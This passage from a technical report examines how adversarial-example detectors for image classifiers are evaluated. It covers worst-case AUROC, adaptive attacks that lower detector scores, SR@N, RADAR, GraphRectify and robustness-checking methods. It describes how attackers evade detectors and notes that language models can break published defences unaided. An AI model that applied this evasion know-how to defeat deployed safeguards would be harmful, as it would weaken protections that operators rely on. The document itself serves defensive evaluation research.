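| Both | 66% | 80% |

Training on both attacks gave a compromise that did worse on each attack than training on that attack alone. The attacks differed in budget as well as objective, with a budget of 5 for the Gini attack and 1.2 for the cross-entropy attack, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the objective. The test set was also small, so chance could account for part of the nine-point fall.

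The effect is much larger for some real detectors. With PGD at an $L_2$ budget of 2 on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing had an AUROC of 0.993 against the cross-entropy objective but 0.711 against Gini impurity, presumably because squeezing can't much change the prediction of a classifier that the attack has left undecided. For another detector, based on local intrinsic dimensionality (how an image's activations are spaced relative to their neighbours), Gini impurity was often the easiest objective to detect.

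The main experiments cover five detectors. Three needed adversarial examples for training, and the researchers gave them only PGD examples with an $L_\infty$ budget of about 8/255. The other two were trained only on clean images. The table shows AUROCs. The $L_\infty$ columns compare the four objectives taken one at a time with all four together, and the overall columns average the worst-case results over all groups of attacks.

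| Detector | Training | CIFAR-10 $L_\infty$, one objective | CIFAR-10 $L_\infty$, all four | CIFAR-10 overall | MNIST overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scene statistics | PGD | 0.737 to 0.772 | 0.719 | 0.718 | 0.907 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | PGD | 0.713 to 0.820 | 0.538 | 0.640 | 0.854 |
| Kernel density with dropout | PGD | 0.537 to 0.681 | 0.368 | 0.530 | 0.515 |
| Feature squeezing | Clean only | 0.582 to 0.775 | 0.527 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
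| MagNet (reconstruction error) | Clean only | 0.792 to 0.802 | 0.780 | 0.646 | 0.934 |

On CIFAR-10, catching every version of 95% of the images would mean flagging between 66% and 95% of clean images, depending on the detector. Training on PGD gave no consistent advantage over training on clean images alone.

The scene-statistics detector, which looks for departures from the regularities of ordinary photographs, was the best overall on CIFAR-10 but also had the most severe failure. At the four $L_\infty$ budgets for which the researchers ran only PGD, FGSM and BIM, its worst-case AUROC averaged about 0.90. At a fifth budget they added Square Attack, which tries random changes without using gradients, and the AUROC was 0.094. The AUROC was exactly the same under each objective taken alone, so Square Attack almost certainly caused the drop. The detector must have generally given those images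 lower scores than clean ones.

One possible response is to combine the outputs of several existing detectors. In a later paper by some of the same researchers, *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023), this consistently worked better than any single detector against simultaneous attacks. MEAD also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the detector. *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (2024) drops that assumption.

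### Why worst-case scores depend on the list of attacks

Adding an attack to the list cannot raise the worst-case detection rate on a fixed set of images. If a detector catches each attack 90% of the time and its misses are independent, its worst-case rate is 73% with three attacks and 28% with twelve. The detector is the same, so a worst-case rate means little without the list of attacks used.

MagNet's results show how much adding one attack can matter. On CIFAR-10, its worst-case AUROC against PGD, FGSM and BIM was 0.970 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.25 and 0.980 at 0.5. At 0.3125, the test also included the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the AUROC was 0.526. A plot of AUROC against budget would show a dip there that has nothing to do with the budget. Comparisons between distances have the same problem. Granese and colleagues ran 12 or 13 attacks per image in most of their $L_\infty$ tests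 but only four in each $L_1$ test, and they give this as the reason the $L_\infty$ attacks seem harder to detect.

Even the AUROC of a useless detector depends on the number of attacks. Suppose a detector gives every input an independent random score, and $k$ attacks succeed on each image. The lowest of the $k$ scores exceeds a clean score only if the clean score is the lowest of all $k+1$, so

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

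With one attack this is the familiar 0.5, but with nine it is 0.1. About nine attacks succeeded per image in the $L_\infty$ tests with all four objectives, compared with two to four when the researchers used one objective at a time. Part of the fall between those two columns of the table therefore comes from counting more attacks. For the same reason, the kernel-density detector's 0.368 doesn't show that it is worse than random. (Real detectors give related scores to versions of the same picture, so the true chance level lies somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5.)

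Adding an attack can also raise the published detection rate, because it can bring in new images. Suppose the first attack fools the classifier on 50 of 100 images and the detector catches 40 of those, a rate of 80%. A second attack fools the classifier on all 100 images and the detector catches every one. The worst-case rate is now 90%, although the detector still misses the same ten attacks. Granese and colleagues use this effect to explain why some of their single-objective results are worse than the combined ones. An evaluator can avoid it by reporting the share of *all* source images for which some attack both fools the classifier and passes the detector. That share is 10% both before and after the second attack is added, and adding attacks can never lower it.

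Worst-case scores are therefore suitable for comparing detectors on the same images with the same attacks, classifier and budgets. Reports should also give the detection rate for each attack beside these scores, so that readers can see whether one attack alone lowered them.

### A detector trained only on PGD

In October 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran a cross-attack test on their detector for vision-language models. The detector measures how well an image matches 70 general text prompts, on subjects such as animals, vehicles and food, and summarizes the results in 43 numbers. Some of these describe how the matches change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred.

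They trained the detector on PGD examples and tested it on four other attacks without retraining. MI-FGSM is an iterative form of FGSM with momentum, and Flow bends the image instead of changing pixel values one by one. With three datasets and three versions of the vision-language model, there were nine results for each attack. The averages below are calculated from the published AUROCs:

| Attack | Trained on the same attack, mean | Trained on PGD, mean | Trained on PGD, range |
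|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.984 | 0.968 | 0.922 to 0.998 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.978 | 0.950 | 0.924 to 0.995 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.981 | 0.945 | 0.904 to 0.987 |
| Flow | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.901 to 0.966 |

The detector clearly learned something that isn't specific to PGD. But Flow was the easiest of the four attacks to detect when the detector had trained on Flow, and the hardest when it had trained on PGD, so the difficulty here came from unfamiliarity. AutoAttack and MI-FGSM are less demanding tests because AutoAttack contains improved versions of PGD, and MI-FGSM takes the same kind of gradient steps as PGD with the same budget.

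A much simpler detector uses only the highest probability in the model's prediction and is not trained on any attack. It had a higher AUROC than the PGD-trained detector in 10 of the 36 comparisons, eight of them on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Against Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was far lower, at 0.66 to 0.73 compared with 0.90 to 0.97 for the PGD-trained detector.

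Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't report what share of images from the new attacks the detector catches at a threshold chosen beforehand. They give a detection rate at a 5% false positive rate only for PGD on CIFAR-10 with one version of the model, where it is 92.85%. If the detector's scores for clean and adversarial images followed normal curves of equal width, the AUROC in that test would imply a rate of about 93%, close to the reported figure. The same approximation predicts that at the lowest AUROC on an unseen attack, 0.901, the detector would catch about 57% of adversarial images at a 5% false positive rate and 31% at 1%. Those are guesses, and they assume that the operator could set the threshold correctly. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also give no success rates for the attacks, so some of the images they count as adversarial may not have fooled the model.

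## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

An unfamiliar attack may get past a detector by accident, but an adaptive attacker deliberately changes the image until its score is low enough to pass. A confusion matrix from a fixed set of images can't predict how often this will work, because whoever made those images wasn't trying to lower the score.

Suppose an attacker studies the detector in the running example and finds a way to lower the mean adversarial score from 2 to 0.5 while still fooling the classifier. At threshold 1.0, the detection rate falls from 84% to 31%. The false positive rate stays at 16%, and accuracy on a balanced set falls from 84% to 57%. To catch 84% of attacks again, the operator would have to lower the threshold to −0.5, which would flag 69% of clean images. The attacker could then respond to the new threshold.

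Testing on more ordinary attacks doesn't solve this. Those attacks change the detector's score only as a side effect, while an adaptive attacker searches for changes to the input that lower it.

### What the attacker is trying to do

An adaptive attacker tries to make the classifier assign a wrong label while keeping the detector score below the threshold and the change to the input within the budget. An attacker unaware of the detector doesn't try to control its score. An adaptive test measures how much harder this extra requirement makes the attack.

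When an attacker must also evade a detector, fewer attacks can succeed within a fixed limit on the size of the change, or the changes can get bigger if there is no limit. Carlini and Wagner mostly measured the size of the change in 2017, while recent papers mostly measure the success rate within a fixed limit.

An attacker must fool both the classifier and the detector, and changes that help with one can hinder the other. An attack may push an image far below the detector's threshold while the classifier still labels it correctly, or fool the classifier thoroughly and get flagged. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call the first a waste of the perturbation budget, and the second wastes it on the classifier instead. Both count as failures, even though a better attack on the same image might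 have succeeded, so the success rate in an adaptive test is a lower limit on what a skilled attacker could achieve.

### Designing the test

The evaluator sets the threshold before running the adaptive attack because, in real use, the operator sets it and the attacker then studies the resulting detector. Choosing it after seeing the attack gives the defender an advantage that no operator has. Clean images are enough to set the threshold. Yun and colleagues, for example, use separate groups of clean images to train the parts of their detector, to put its two scores on a common scale, and to set the threshold.

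The evaluator then states what the attacker knows about the classifier and, separately, about the detector. For example, *AdvQDet* (2024), which presents a detector for attacks that send a model many queries, tests three attackers. The first uses a published strategy for avoiding such detectors, the second knows which image encoder the detector uses, and the third knows every detail of the detector but still can't see inside the classifier.

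An attack succeeds only if the classifier gets the image wrong *and* the detector passes it. The separate rates for these two events aren't enough to calculate how often both happen. If 70% of the attacked images fool the classifier and 60% pass the detector, the share that do both could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

The budget, which limits how much the attacker can change the picture, should be the same as in the test with the unaware attacker. If it is larger, a drop in detection might come from the larger changes, and with no limit the attacker could replace the picture with a different one. An evaluator who instead measures how large a change the attacker needs should report that size with and without the detector.

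Finally, the success rate needs a false positive rate beside it. Bryniarski and colleagues combine the two in a measure they call the attack success rate at N, or SR@N. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector flags N% of clean inputs, and then computes

$$\text{SR@}N = \frac{\text{attacked images that fool the classifier and pass the detector}}{\text{all attacked images}}$$

The attacks are targeted, so "fool" means that the classifier gives the label the attacker chose. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that 94% of the images fooled the classifier and the detector flagged none of those, or that all the images fooled the classifier and the detector flagged 6%. Either way, the attacker gets the same number of wrong labels past the detector.

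If every attack in the running example fools the classifier, the figures are:

| False positive rate | Threshold | Success, unaware attacker | Success, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.326 | 63% | 97% |
| 5% | 1.645 | 36% | 87% |
| 16% | 1.0 | 16% | 69% |
| 50% | 0 | 2% | 31% |

Bryniarski and colleagues report SR@5 and SR@50, the attack's success rates when the detector's false positive rate is set to 5% and 50%. They treat 50% as an extreme upper limit. If an attack still succeeds often at that setting, no practical threshold will make the detector effective against it.

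They also give the full ROC curve, so a reader can look up detection at other false positive rates. But the area under that curve can be very misleading when the attacker knows the threshold. Suppose an attacker gives every image in the running example a score of 1.64, just under the threshold of 1.645. The detector catches none of them, yet each one scores above about 95% of clean images, so the AUROC is 0.95, higher than the 0.921 for the unaware attacker. A slightly lower threshold would catch them all, but only until the attacker aims slightly lower too. Ideally, each point on the curve should come from an attack aimed at that point's threshold.

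### The ten detectors of 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods this way, and none withstood an attacker with full knowledge. By their count, five of the ten gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two gave a useful amount only on simple images. The table shows some of the detectors that did reasonably well against the unaware attacker. The last two columns give the average $L_2$ size of a successful attack.

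| Detector | Dataset | Caught, unaware attacker | Change needed without the detector | Change needed to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Gong and colleagues | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Metzen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

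The detector by Grosse and colleagues caught 98.5% of attacks from someone who didn't know about it and none from someone who did. The attacker who knew about it needed changes only 10% larger. For Metzen's detector the increase was 34%, but the altered photographs still looked identical to the originals.

Kernel density estimation, which relies on the classifier's activations, did better on MNIST. Evading it took an average change of 3.81, large enough that people begin to notice something wrong with the digit. On CIFAR-10, however, it failed even against an attacker who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner therefore advise against testing only on MNIST.

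They also tested an attacker with limited knowledge, who lacks the model parameters and has to develop the attack on a substitute. Against Grosse's detector, this attack worked 98% of the time with an average change of 5.3, more than twice the 2.26 needed with the parameters. Nearly all of the increase came from not having the classifier's parameters. The same kind of attack on an unprotected classifier needed a change of 5.1, so the detector added about 4%.

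In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues evaded four later detectors that nobody had yet broken, reducing the classifiers' accuracy to 0% while the detectors did worse than random guessing.

### A weak adaptive test is misleading

The dropout detector could easily have looked effective in the 2017 study if Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first attack. That attack used the approach that had worked on the trained networks, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They then found that the attack's search was working badly because of how they had set it up. A redesigned attack succeeded 98% of the time.

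If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have had an honest adaptive test showing that the detector caught 60% of attacks from someone who knew everything about it. That would still look impressive in 2026. (They did give the detector some credit. Evading it on CIFAR-10 took changes five times as large, though still invisible, and they considered it the only one of the ten that was not completely broken.)

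Inadequate adaptive tests are common. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, all of which the inventors had tried to test with adaptive attacks. The inventors' own adaptive test is necessary, but it isn't strong evidence by itself. Someone who has spent a year building a detector may not be the best person to break it, and if their attack fails because it was weak, the result looks the same as the robustness they hoped to find.

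Outsiders can find mistakes that a defence's developers and reviewers missed. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a bug in the evaluation code of a defence that a top security conference had accepted. The defence was not presented as a detector. After Carlini corrected one line of the code, the defended model's accuracy under attack fell to 0%. The developers then changed the defence twice, and Carlini broke both new versions.

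Outside tests of a detector depend on access to its code. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they tested because the inventors hadn't released the code, even when asked. The tests also depend on someone choosing to run them, and Carlini is surprised that so few people try to break such defences when hundreds could. If nobody has published a successful attack on a detector, the most likely reason may be that nobody has tried to break it.

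### RADAR: retraining on adaptive attacks

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) present RADAR, a method for training detectors, in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network to tell clean images from attacked ones. They then attack both networks together, add the resulting images to the detector's training data, and repeat.

The experiments covered six network designs on CIFAR-10, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and on 50 of the ImageNet classes. The attacker knew everything about both networks and had an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. Before the retraining, every detector had an AUROC of 1.00 against ordinary PGD. Against two adaptive attacks from Bryniarski and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.00 in 15 of the 18 combinations of design and dataset, meaning that the detector rated practically every attacked image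 as cleaner than the clean ones. SR@5 was between 37% and 100%.

After the retraining, the AUROC against the same two attacks was 0.94 to 1.00, and SR@5 was at most 6%. The retraining didn't alter the classifier, so its accuracy on clean images stayed the same, but any clean image that the detector flags is still a false positive.

The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the retraining stops these two attacks, but weaker evidence that it stops knowledgeable attackers in general. One of the two attacks supplied the training examples, the other is closely related to it, and all the attacks used the $L_\infty$ distance.

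Another result suggests that the attacks missed some adversarial images that would have worked. When Lapid and colleagues varied the budget, SR@5 reached 17% at some settings and generally fell as the budget grew. An image that fools both networks with a small change is also allowed under a larger budget, so the true success rate at 16/255 must be at least as high as the rate at any smaller budget. The 6% is therefore probably too low.

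No outside group appears to have published an attack on RADAR or a failed attempt at one.

### GraphRectify: four adaptive attacks, one fixed threshold

GraphRectify, from October 2026, reads a classifier's activations at several stages. Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed it for an operator who replaces the classifier but wants to keep the detector, and they mainly ask whether adapting the old detector works better than training a new one.

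GraphRectify, which adapts an old detector to a changed classifier, faced four attacks that target the classifier and detector together, all with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The tests covered three datasets, three changes of classifier, five amounts of training data and three repetitions, for a total of 540 results per method. GraphRectify's average AUROC was 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch. Since both methods faced the same images and each was attacked directly, this supports the claim that adapting the old detector helps, at least when there is enough data. With only 1% of the data, training from scratch did better.

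It is much harder to tell how often an informed attacker would succeed. The paper gives the classifier's accuracy under attack, 9%, and the detector's accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, which is 70.8%. It gives no false positive rate and no count of images that beat both. If half the test images were clean, an accuracy of 70.8% could mean any of the following:

| Clean images flagged | Attacked images caught | Attacked images that fool both |
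|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42% | 49% to 58% |
| 5% | 47% | 44% to 53% |
| 20% | 62% | 29% to 38% |
| 40% | 82% | 9% to 18% |

The last column is a range because the 9% of images that the classifier still got right could have either passed the detector or been flagged by it. Reporting the success rate at a 5% false positive rate would have given a single figure.

The threshold of 0.5 may also have been a poor choice. If the scores followed normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.877 would allow an accuracy of about 79% at the best threshold. The detector was trained only on attacks against the classifier, so 0.5 would tend to be too high for an attack that also lowers the detector's score.

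Oddly, the simplest of the four attacks, a single-step version of FGSM, evaded the detector best, with an AUROC of 0.836, and the longest, with 100 steps, did worst, at 0.912. One possible reason is that the longer attacks were directed too much at fooling the classifier and too little at evading the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far gave these two aims the same fixed weights in every experiment. Another is that FGSM may have failed more often to fool the classifier, and images that don't fool it tend to look clean. The published averages can't separate the two explanations, because they pool the classifier's accuracy over all four attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far call for stronger adaptive tests and for other kinds of perturbation.

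### Signature-guided verification: the most informative test of the three

A month later, Vashagh and Razavi-Far published *Learning to Verify*, which presents the verifier described at the start of this report, a second classifier that checks the first one's answer. It is trained on attacks that target both networks at once. The "signatures" in the method's name are patterns of activations typical of genuine images of each class, and the training attacks are also designed to imitate these patterns.

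The evaluation follows nearly all the steps above. A separate set of clean images fixes the thresholds, and the measured false positive rates are 5.1% to 5.6%. Each test uses 1,000 images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and gave the attacker's chosen label afterwards. The researchers checked that every image stayed within its budget. They then report the bypass rate, the share of these images that the detector passes:

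| Dataset | Three $L_\infty$ attacks, budget 8/255 | One $L_2$ attack, budget 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% to 58% | 96% |
| SVHN | 56% to 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 51% | 38% |

The bypass rate leaves out attacks that failed to fool the classifier, while SR@N counts them as failures. The difference is small here because at least 96% of the attacks fooled the classifier. A bypass rate of 57% would correspond to an SR@N of 55% to 57%.

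So an informed attacker gets through more than half the time. That is good by the standards of the field, but still poor for anyone who wants to rely on the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also attacked four existing detectors, targeting the score that each one uses, and 97% to 100% of the attacks got through. The comparison is fair because every detector faced an attack designed for it.

The $L_2$ column shows that protection against one type of attack can fail to extend to another. The verifier trained only on $L_\infty$ attacks, and it stopped almost no $L_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The size of the $L_2$ budget may be part of the reason. On images of 32 × 32 pixels, an $L_\infty$ change of 8/255 can't exceed an $L_2$ distance of 1.74, well below the budget of 3.0. STL-10 images are 96 × 96 pixels. If the researchers used them at full size, which the longer running time suggests,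 a change of 8/255 could reach an $L_2$ distance of 5.2, which is more than the budget allows. That would help to explain why the verifier did better against the $L_2$ attack on STL-10.

In these results, the AUROC for the $L_2$ attack on SVHN was misleading. It was 0.715, well above chance, but at a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images, the verifier flagged only 2.4% of attacked ones.

Two further experiments show that the protection comes from the training on adaptive attacks. Without this training, the verifier's bypass rate in one CIFAR-10 comparison rose from 54% to 99.8%, and its AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.01. The signatures improve the verifier's accuracy on clean images but don't help detection. Without them, the bypass rate of the $L_\infty$ attacks was slightly lower (51% instead of 57% on CIFAR-10).

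That collapse makes GraphRectify's result harder to believe. GraphRectify had no adaptive training either, but its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.915 under adaptive attacks with the same budget. One of the four detectors that the verifier study broke also used activations, though much more simply, and its AUROC was 0.03. It seems more likely that the attacks on GraphRectify were too weak than that its design is unusually hard to evade.

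RADAR, which did have adaptive training, reports that attacks with twice the budget succeed at most 6% of the time, compared with more than 50% for the verifier. The detectors and attacks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to justify running the same attacks on both.

All the results for GraphRectify and the verifier come from the lab that built them. Both papers are only weeks old, so outsiders have had little time to test the methods. The verifier's code is public, which should make it easier to test.

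### When a test with an unaware attacker is still useful

Carlini and Wagner say researchers must show that a detector catches ordinary attacks and that an attacker who knows about the detector can't evade it. This standard is right for anyone who claims that a detector is secure, but an operator may have a more modest aim.

Many attackers will use whatever program is easiest to download. A detector that stops those programs removes some of the problem, and its detection rate against unaware attackers is the right measure of how much. In the running example at threshold 1.645, the detector catches 64% of ordinary attacks and 13% of adaptive ones. If one attack in ten is adaptive, it catches 59% of the total. That figure overstates the benefit if adaptive attackers also do the most harm, which seems likely. The test also has to use the attacks that unaware attackers really use. The attackers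 in NIST's phishing example cropped and blurred their images, and we would learn little about them from a test with PGD.

A detector that catches only careless attackers is also useful for monitoring whether attacks are happening. The number of flags, corrected for false alarms, gives a rough minimum for the number of attacks. A month with few flags doesn't show that attacks were rare, because the detector misses careful attackers. If the system only records its flags instead of blocking inputs, attackers get no sign that a detector exists and have less reason to adapt.

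Hiding a detector's parameters protects it less than it might seem to, because an attacker can still build a substitute, as the 2017 results show. Restricting what the attacker can do helps more. If an attacker has no copy of the classifier and must query it repeatedly, a detector can look for patterns across the queries as well as signs of tampering in each image. *AdvQDet* tested its detector against six query-based attacks that used the published strategy for avoiding such detectors. The detector caught all six, after three queries on average, and none of the attacks succeeded. It is reasonable to test against only this kind of attacker if the operator keeps the classifier private and the paper states that assumption.

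Assuming that adaptive attackers are rare because they need expert skills is becoming riskier. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences against adversarial examples without human help. One model succeeded on 13% of the real defences and a stronger one on 21%. Those results date from March 2025, and models have become far more capable since.

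### Questions to ask of a paper

A reader can usually find out within a few minutes whether a paper considered an adaptive attacker:

- Does any attack in the paper try to lower the detector's score? If the attacks only target the classifier, the attacker is unaware, even if the abstract says "white-box".
- What does the attacker know about the detector, and is that realistic for the intended use?
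- Did the researchers fix the threshold before they ran the adaptive attack?
- Does a success require both a wrong label and a pass? If the paper gives two separate rates, or only an AUROC, the success rate may be impossible to work out.
- What share of clean inputs does the detector flag at that threshold?
- Is the budget the same as for the unaware attacker, and if not, how much larger are the changes?
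- Did the researchers try more than one adaptive attack, including one of a kind that the detector hadn't trained on, such as an $L_2$ attack on a detector trained with $L_\infty$ attacks?
- If the paper compares detectors, did each one face an attack designed for it?
- Is the code available, and has anyone other than the inventors tried to break the detector?

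## Checking the attack's strength and the claim's plausibility

A weak adaptive attack makes a detector look robust. An evaluator can check for this by trying the attack on a problem where an adversarial example certainly exists, or by working out what else would have to be true if the published numbers were right.

### Planting an adversarial example

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) alter the classifier so that every test image has an adversarial example within the budget. They then run the evaluation's own attack on the altered classifier. If the attack fails there, its failure on the original classifier is no evidence of robustness.

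Most of the classifier stays as it was. A typical network turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer turns those into a label. Zimmermann and colleagues replace only the last layer. For each clean image, they:

1. draw random "inner" images, well within the budget, and "boundary" images, at exactly the maximum distance;
2. compute the features of all these images and of the clean image;
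3. train a new last layer with two labels, so that the clean image and the inner images get one label and the boundary images get the other;
4. run the original attack from the clean image and record whether it finds any image within the budget that has the boundary label.

The evaluator skips any image for which the new layer can't separate the two groups perfectly. For the remaining images, each boundary image is an adversarial example for the altered classifier, because it is within the budget and has a different label from the clean image. The attack's score is the share of test images on which it finds an adversarial example, and the pass mark is 0.95.

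A high score is weak evidence of a strong attack if the adversarial examples are easy to find. So the evaluator also runs a blind search, which tries random images within the budget, about as many as the attack tries. The evaluator can make the test harder by adding inner images or moving the dividing line closer to the boundary images.

Zimmermann and colleagues ran the test at several levels of difficulty on three attacks against one broken defence. The two weaker attacks, which had reduced the defence's measured accuracy to 32% and 8%, found fewer planted examples as the test got harder. The third, which had reduced it to under 1%, found one every time. The researchers recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. The attack passes if it then does much better than the blind search.

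### The version for detectors

An attack on a detector has to make the classifier mislabel an image and get that image past the detector, so Zimmermann and colleagues use two tests. In the regular test, they keep only boundary images that the detector passes, which guarantees that an undetected adversarial example exists. However, the detector may flag hardly any images in this artificial problem, in which case an attack that ignores the detector can still succeed.

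The inverted test reverses the detector's decision. The detector now flags the boundary images, and the attack has to find an image that both gets the wrong label and is flagged. If the detector seldom flags anything, an attack that ignores it will rarely succeed. A sound attack has to pass both tests.

One detector that Zimmermann and colleagues tested examines the classifier's activations. Its inventors had reported a robust accuracy of 99%, using an attack that did not take the detector into account. That attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a new attack that also imitates the activations of an unaltered image. It scored 0.99 and cut the robust accuracy to below 12%, with the detector set to flag 5% of clean images.

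The same tests could help to settle the doubts about the adaptive attacks on GraphRectify.

### What passing the test doesn't prove

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the method to thirteen published defences, three of them detectors. The original attacks failed the test for eleven. Other researchers had already broken nine of those, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. One was the detector above, and the other was a classifier whose inventors' attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The inventors' program had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected this and allowed more steps, the attack found the planted example every time, and the defence's accuracy fell from a reported 60% to at most 1%.

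Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but the researchers had set it to move images away from the label the classifier predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test can't detect this error because the altered classifier always labels the clean image correctly. In the other, the blind search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to be informative.

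For each of the thirteen defences there is also a later attack that broke it. The test is itself a kind of detector, one that flags weak attacks, so it has a confusion matrix too:

| | Failed the test | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, too weak | 11 | 2 |
| Later attack, which broke the defence | 4 | 9 |

The four failures in the second row may not be false alarms, since Zimmermann and colleagues think even better attacks on those defences probably exist. But they show that an attack can fail the test and still break a defence. The score matters mainly when the defence appears to withstand the attack. Even then, a pass shows only that the attack can find examples planted at random, and real ones may be harder to find. All thirteen defences turned out to be weak, so this experiment can't show how the test performs on a robust defence.

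### Robust risk with detection

The other check needs only the published numbers. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) compares a detector's results with the best results for classifiers without detectors. The comparison requires a measure that treats a classifier and its detector as one system $f$, which either labels an input or rejects it.

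A clean image $x$ with the correct label $y$ counts as safe at budget $\epsilon$ only if the system labels $x$ as $y$ and, for every altered version within the budget, either gives the label $y$ or rejects it. The robust risk with detection is the share of images that aren't safe:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{det}}(f) = \Pr\big[f(x) \ne y \ \text{ or }\ f(z) \notin \{y, \text{reject}\} \text{ for some } z \text{ with } d(x,z) \le \epsilon\big]$$

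Robust accuracy with detection is one minus this risk. It counts two kinds of failure, wrong labels that the detector lets through (one cell of the joint table for classifier and detector) and false alarms on clean images. A system that rejects everything therefore scores zero. For a classifier that never rejects, the measure equals ordinary robust accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly at every point within the budget.

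Few papers report this risk, but an ordinary confusion matrix gives an upper limit on it. An image can be unsafe because the classifier gets the clean version wrong, because the detector flags the clean version, or because an attack gets through. Adding the three rates may count some images twice, so

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{det}}(f) \le \text{FPR} + \text{miss rate} + \text{error rate on clean images}$$

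In the running example, the threshold is 1.0 and the classifier labels 92% of clean images correctly, so the limit is 16% + 16% + 8% = 40%. The robust accuracy with detection is therefore at least 60% if no stronger attack exists.

### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr proves that if a system has a robust risk with detection of $\beta$ at budget $\epsilon$, someone can use it to build a classifier that never rejects and has a robust risk of at most $\beta$ at budget $\epsilon/2$. The classifier handles an input $z$ as follows:

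1. Run the system on $z$. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects $z$, search all the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ for one that it doesn't reject, and output that image's label. If there is none, guess.

To see why this works, take an image $x$ that is safe for the system at $\epsilon$, and let an attacker change it to $z$, with $d(x,z) \le \epsilon/2$. The search can't come up empty, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ and the system doesn't reject it. Let $w$ be the image whose label the classifier outputs, which may be $z$ itself. By the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

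$$d(x,w) \le d(x,z) + d(z,w) \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

So $w$ is within the budget at which $x$ is safe, and the system must either reject $w$ or label it correctly. It didn't reject $w$, so the label is correct. Every image that is safe for the detector at $\epsilon$ is therefore safe for the new classifier at $\epsilon/2$.

Suppose a red value is 120 and the system is safe for changes of up to 8, from 112 to 128. An attacker limited to half that change can raise the value to 124. The classifier then searches from 120 to 128, which is inside the safe range and includes the original value.

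Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If noise flips one or two digits, the result is not a valid message, so the receiver can detect the error. The receiver can correct a single flip by choosing the nearer valid message, which turns 001 back into 000. With two flips, the nearer message is the wrong one. In general, a code that detects $t$ errors can correct $t/2$ of them, rounded down. Clean images correspond to the valid messages, and perturbations to the noise.

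The converse also holds. A classifier with robust risk $\beta$ at $\epsilon/2$ gives a system with a robust risk with detection of at most $\beta$ at $\epsilon$. The system rejects an input if any image within $\epsilon/2$ of it gets a different label. Suppose $x$ is safe for the classifier at $\epsilon/2$ and an attacker moves it to $z$, up to $\epsilon$ away. The image halfway between them is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. If the system passes $z$, the halfway image has the same label as $z$, and that label is correct because the halfway image is within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. (The $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ distances always allow a halfway image, though some other distances don't.)

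The classifier built from a detector is at least as accurate on clean images as the detector. But the detector built from a classifier can raise many false alarms, because it rejects every clean image that is too close to the classifier's decision boundary.

### 90% at 8/255, in 2022 and now

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two invented claims about CIFAR-10, both for the $L_\infty$ distance. The first is that a classifier has a robust accuracy of 90% at 4/255. Researchers would have been sceptical, because the best classifier known in 2022 that was trained without extra photographs had about 79%. The second is that a detector has a robust accuracy with detection of 90% at 8/255. By the theorem, this implies that a classifier as good as the one in the first claim exists, yet the second claim sounds more believable because most people assume that detection is easier.

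The record has risen since then. The top classifier on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255, has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first.

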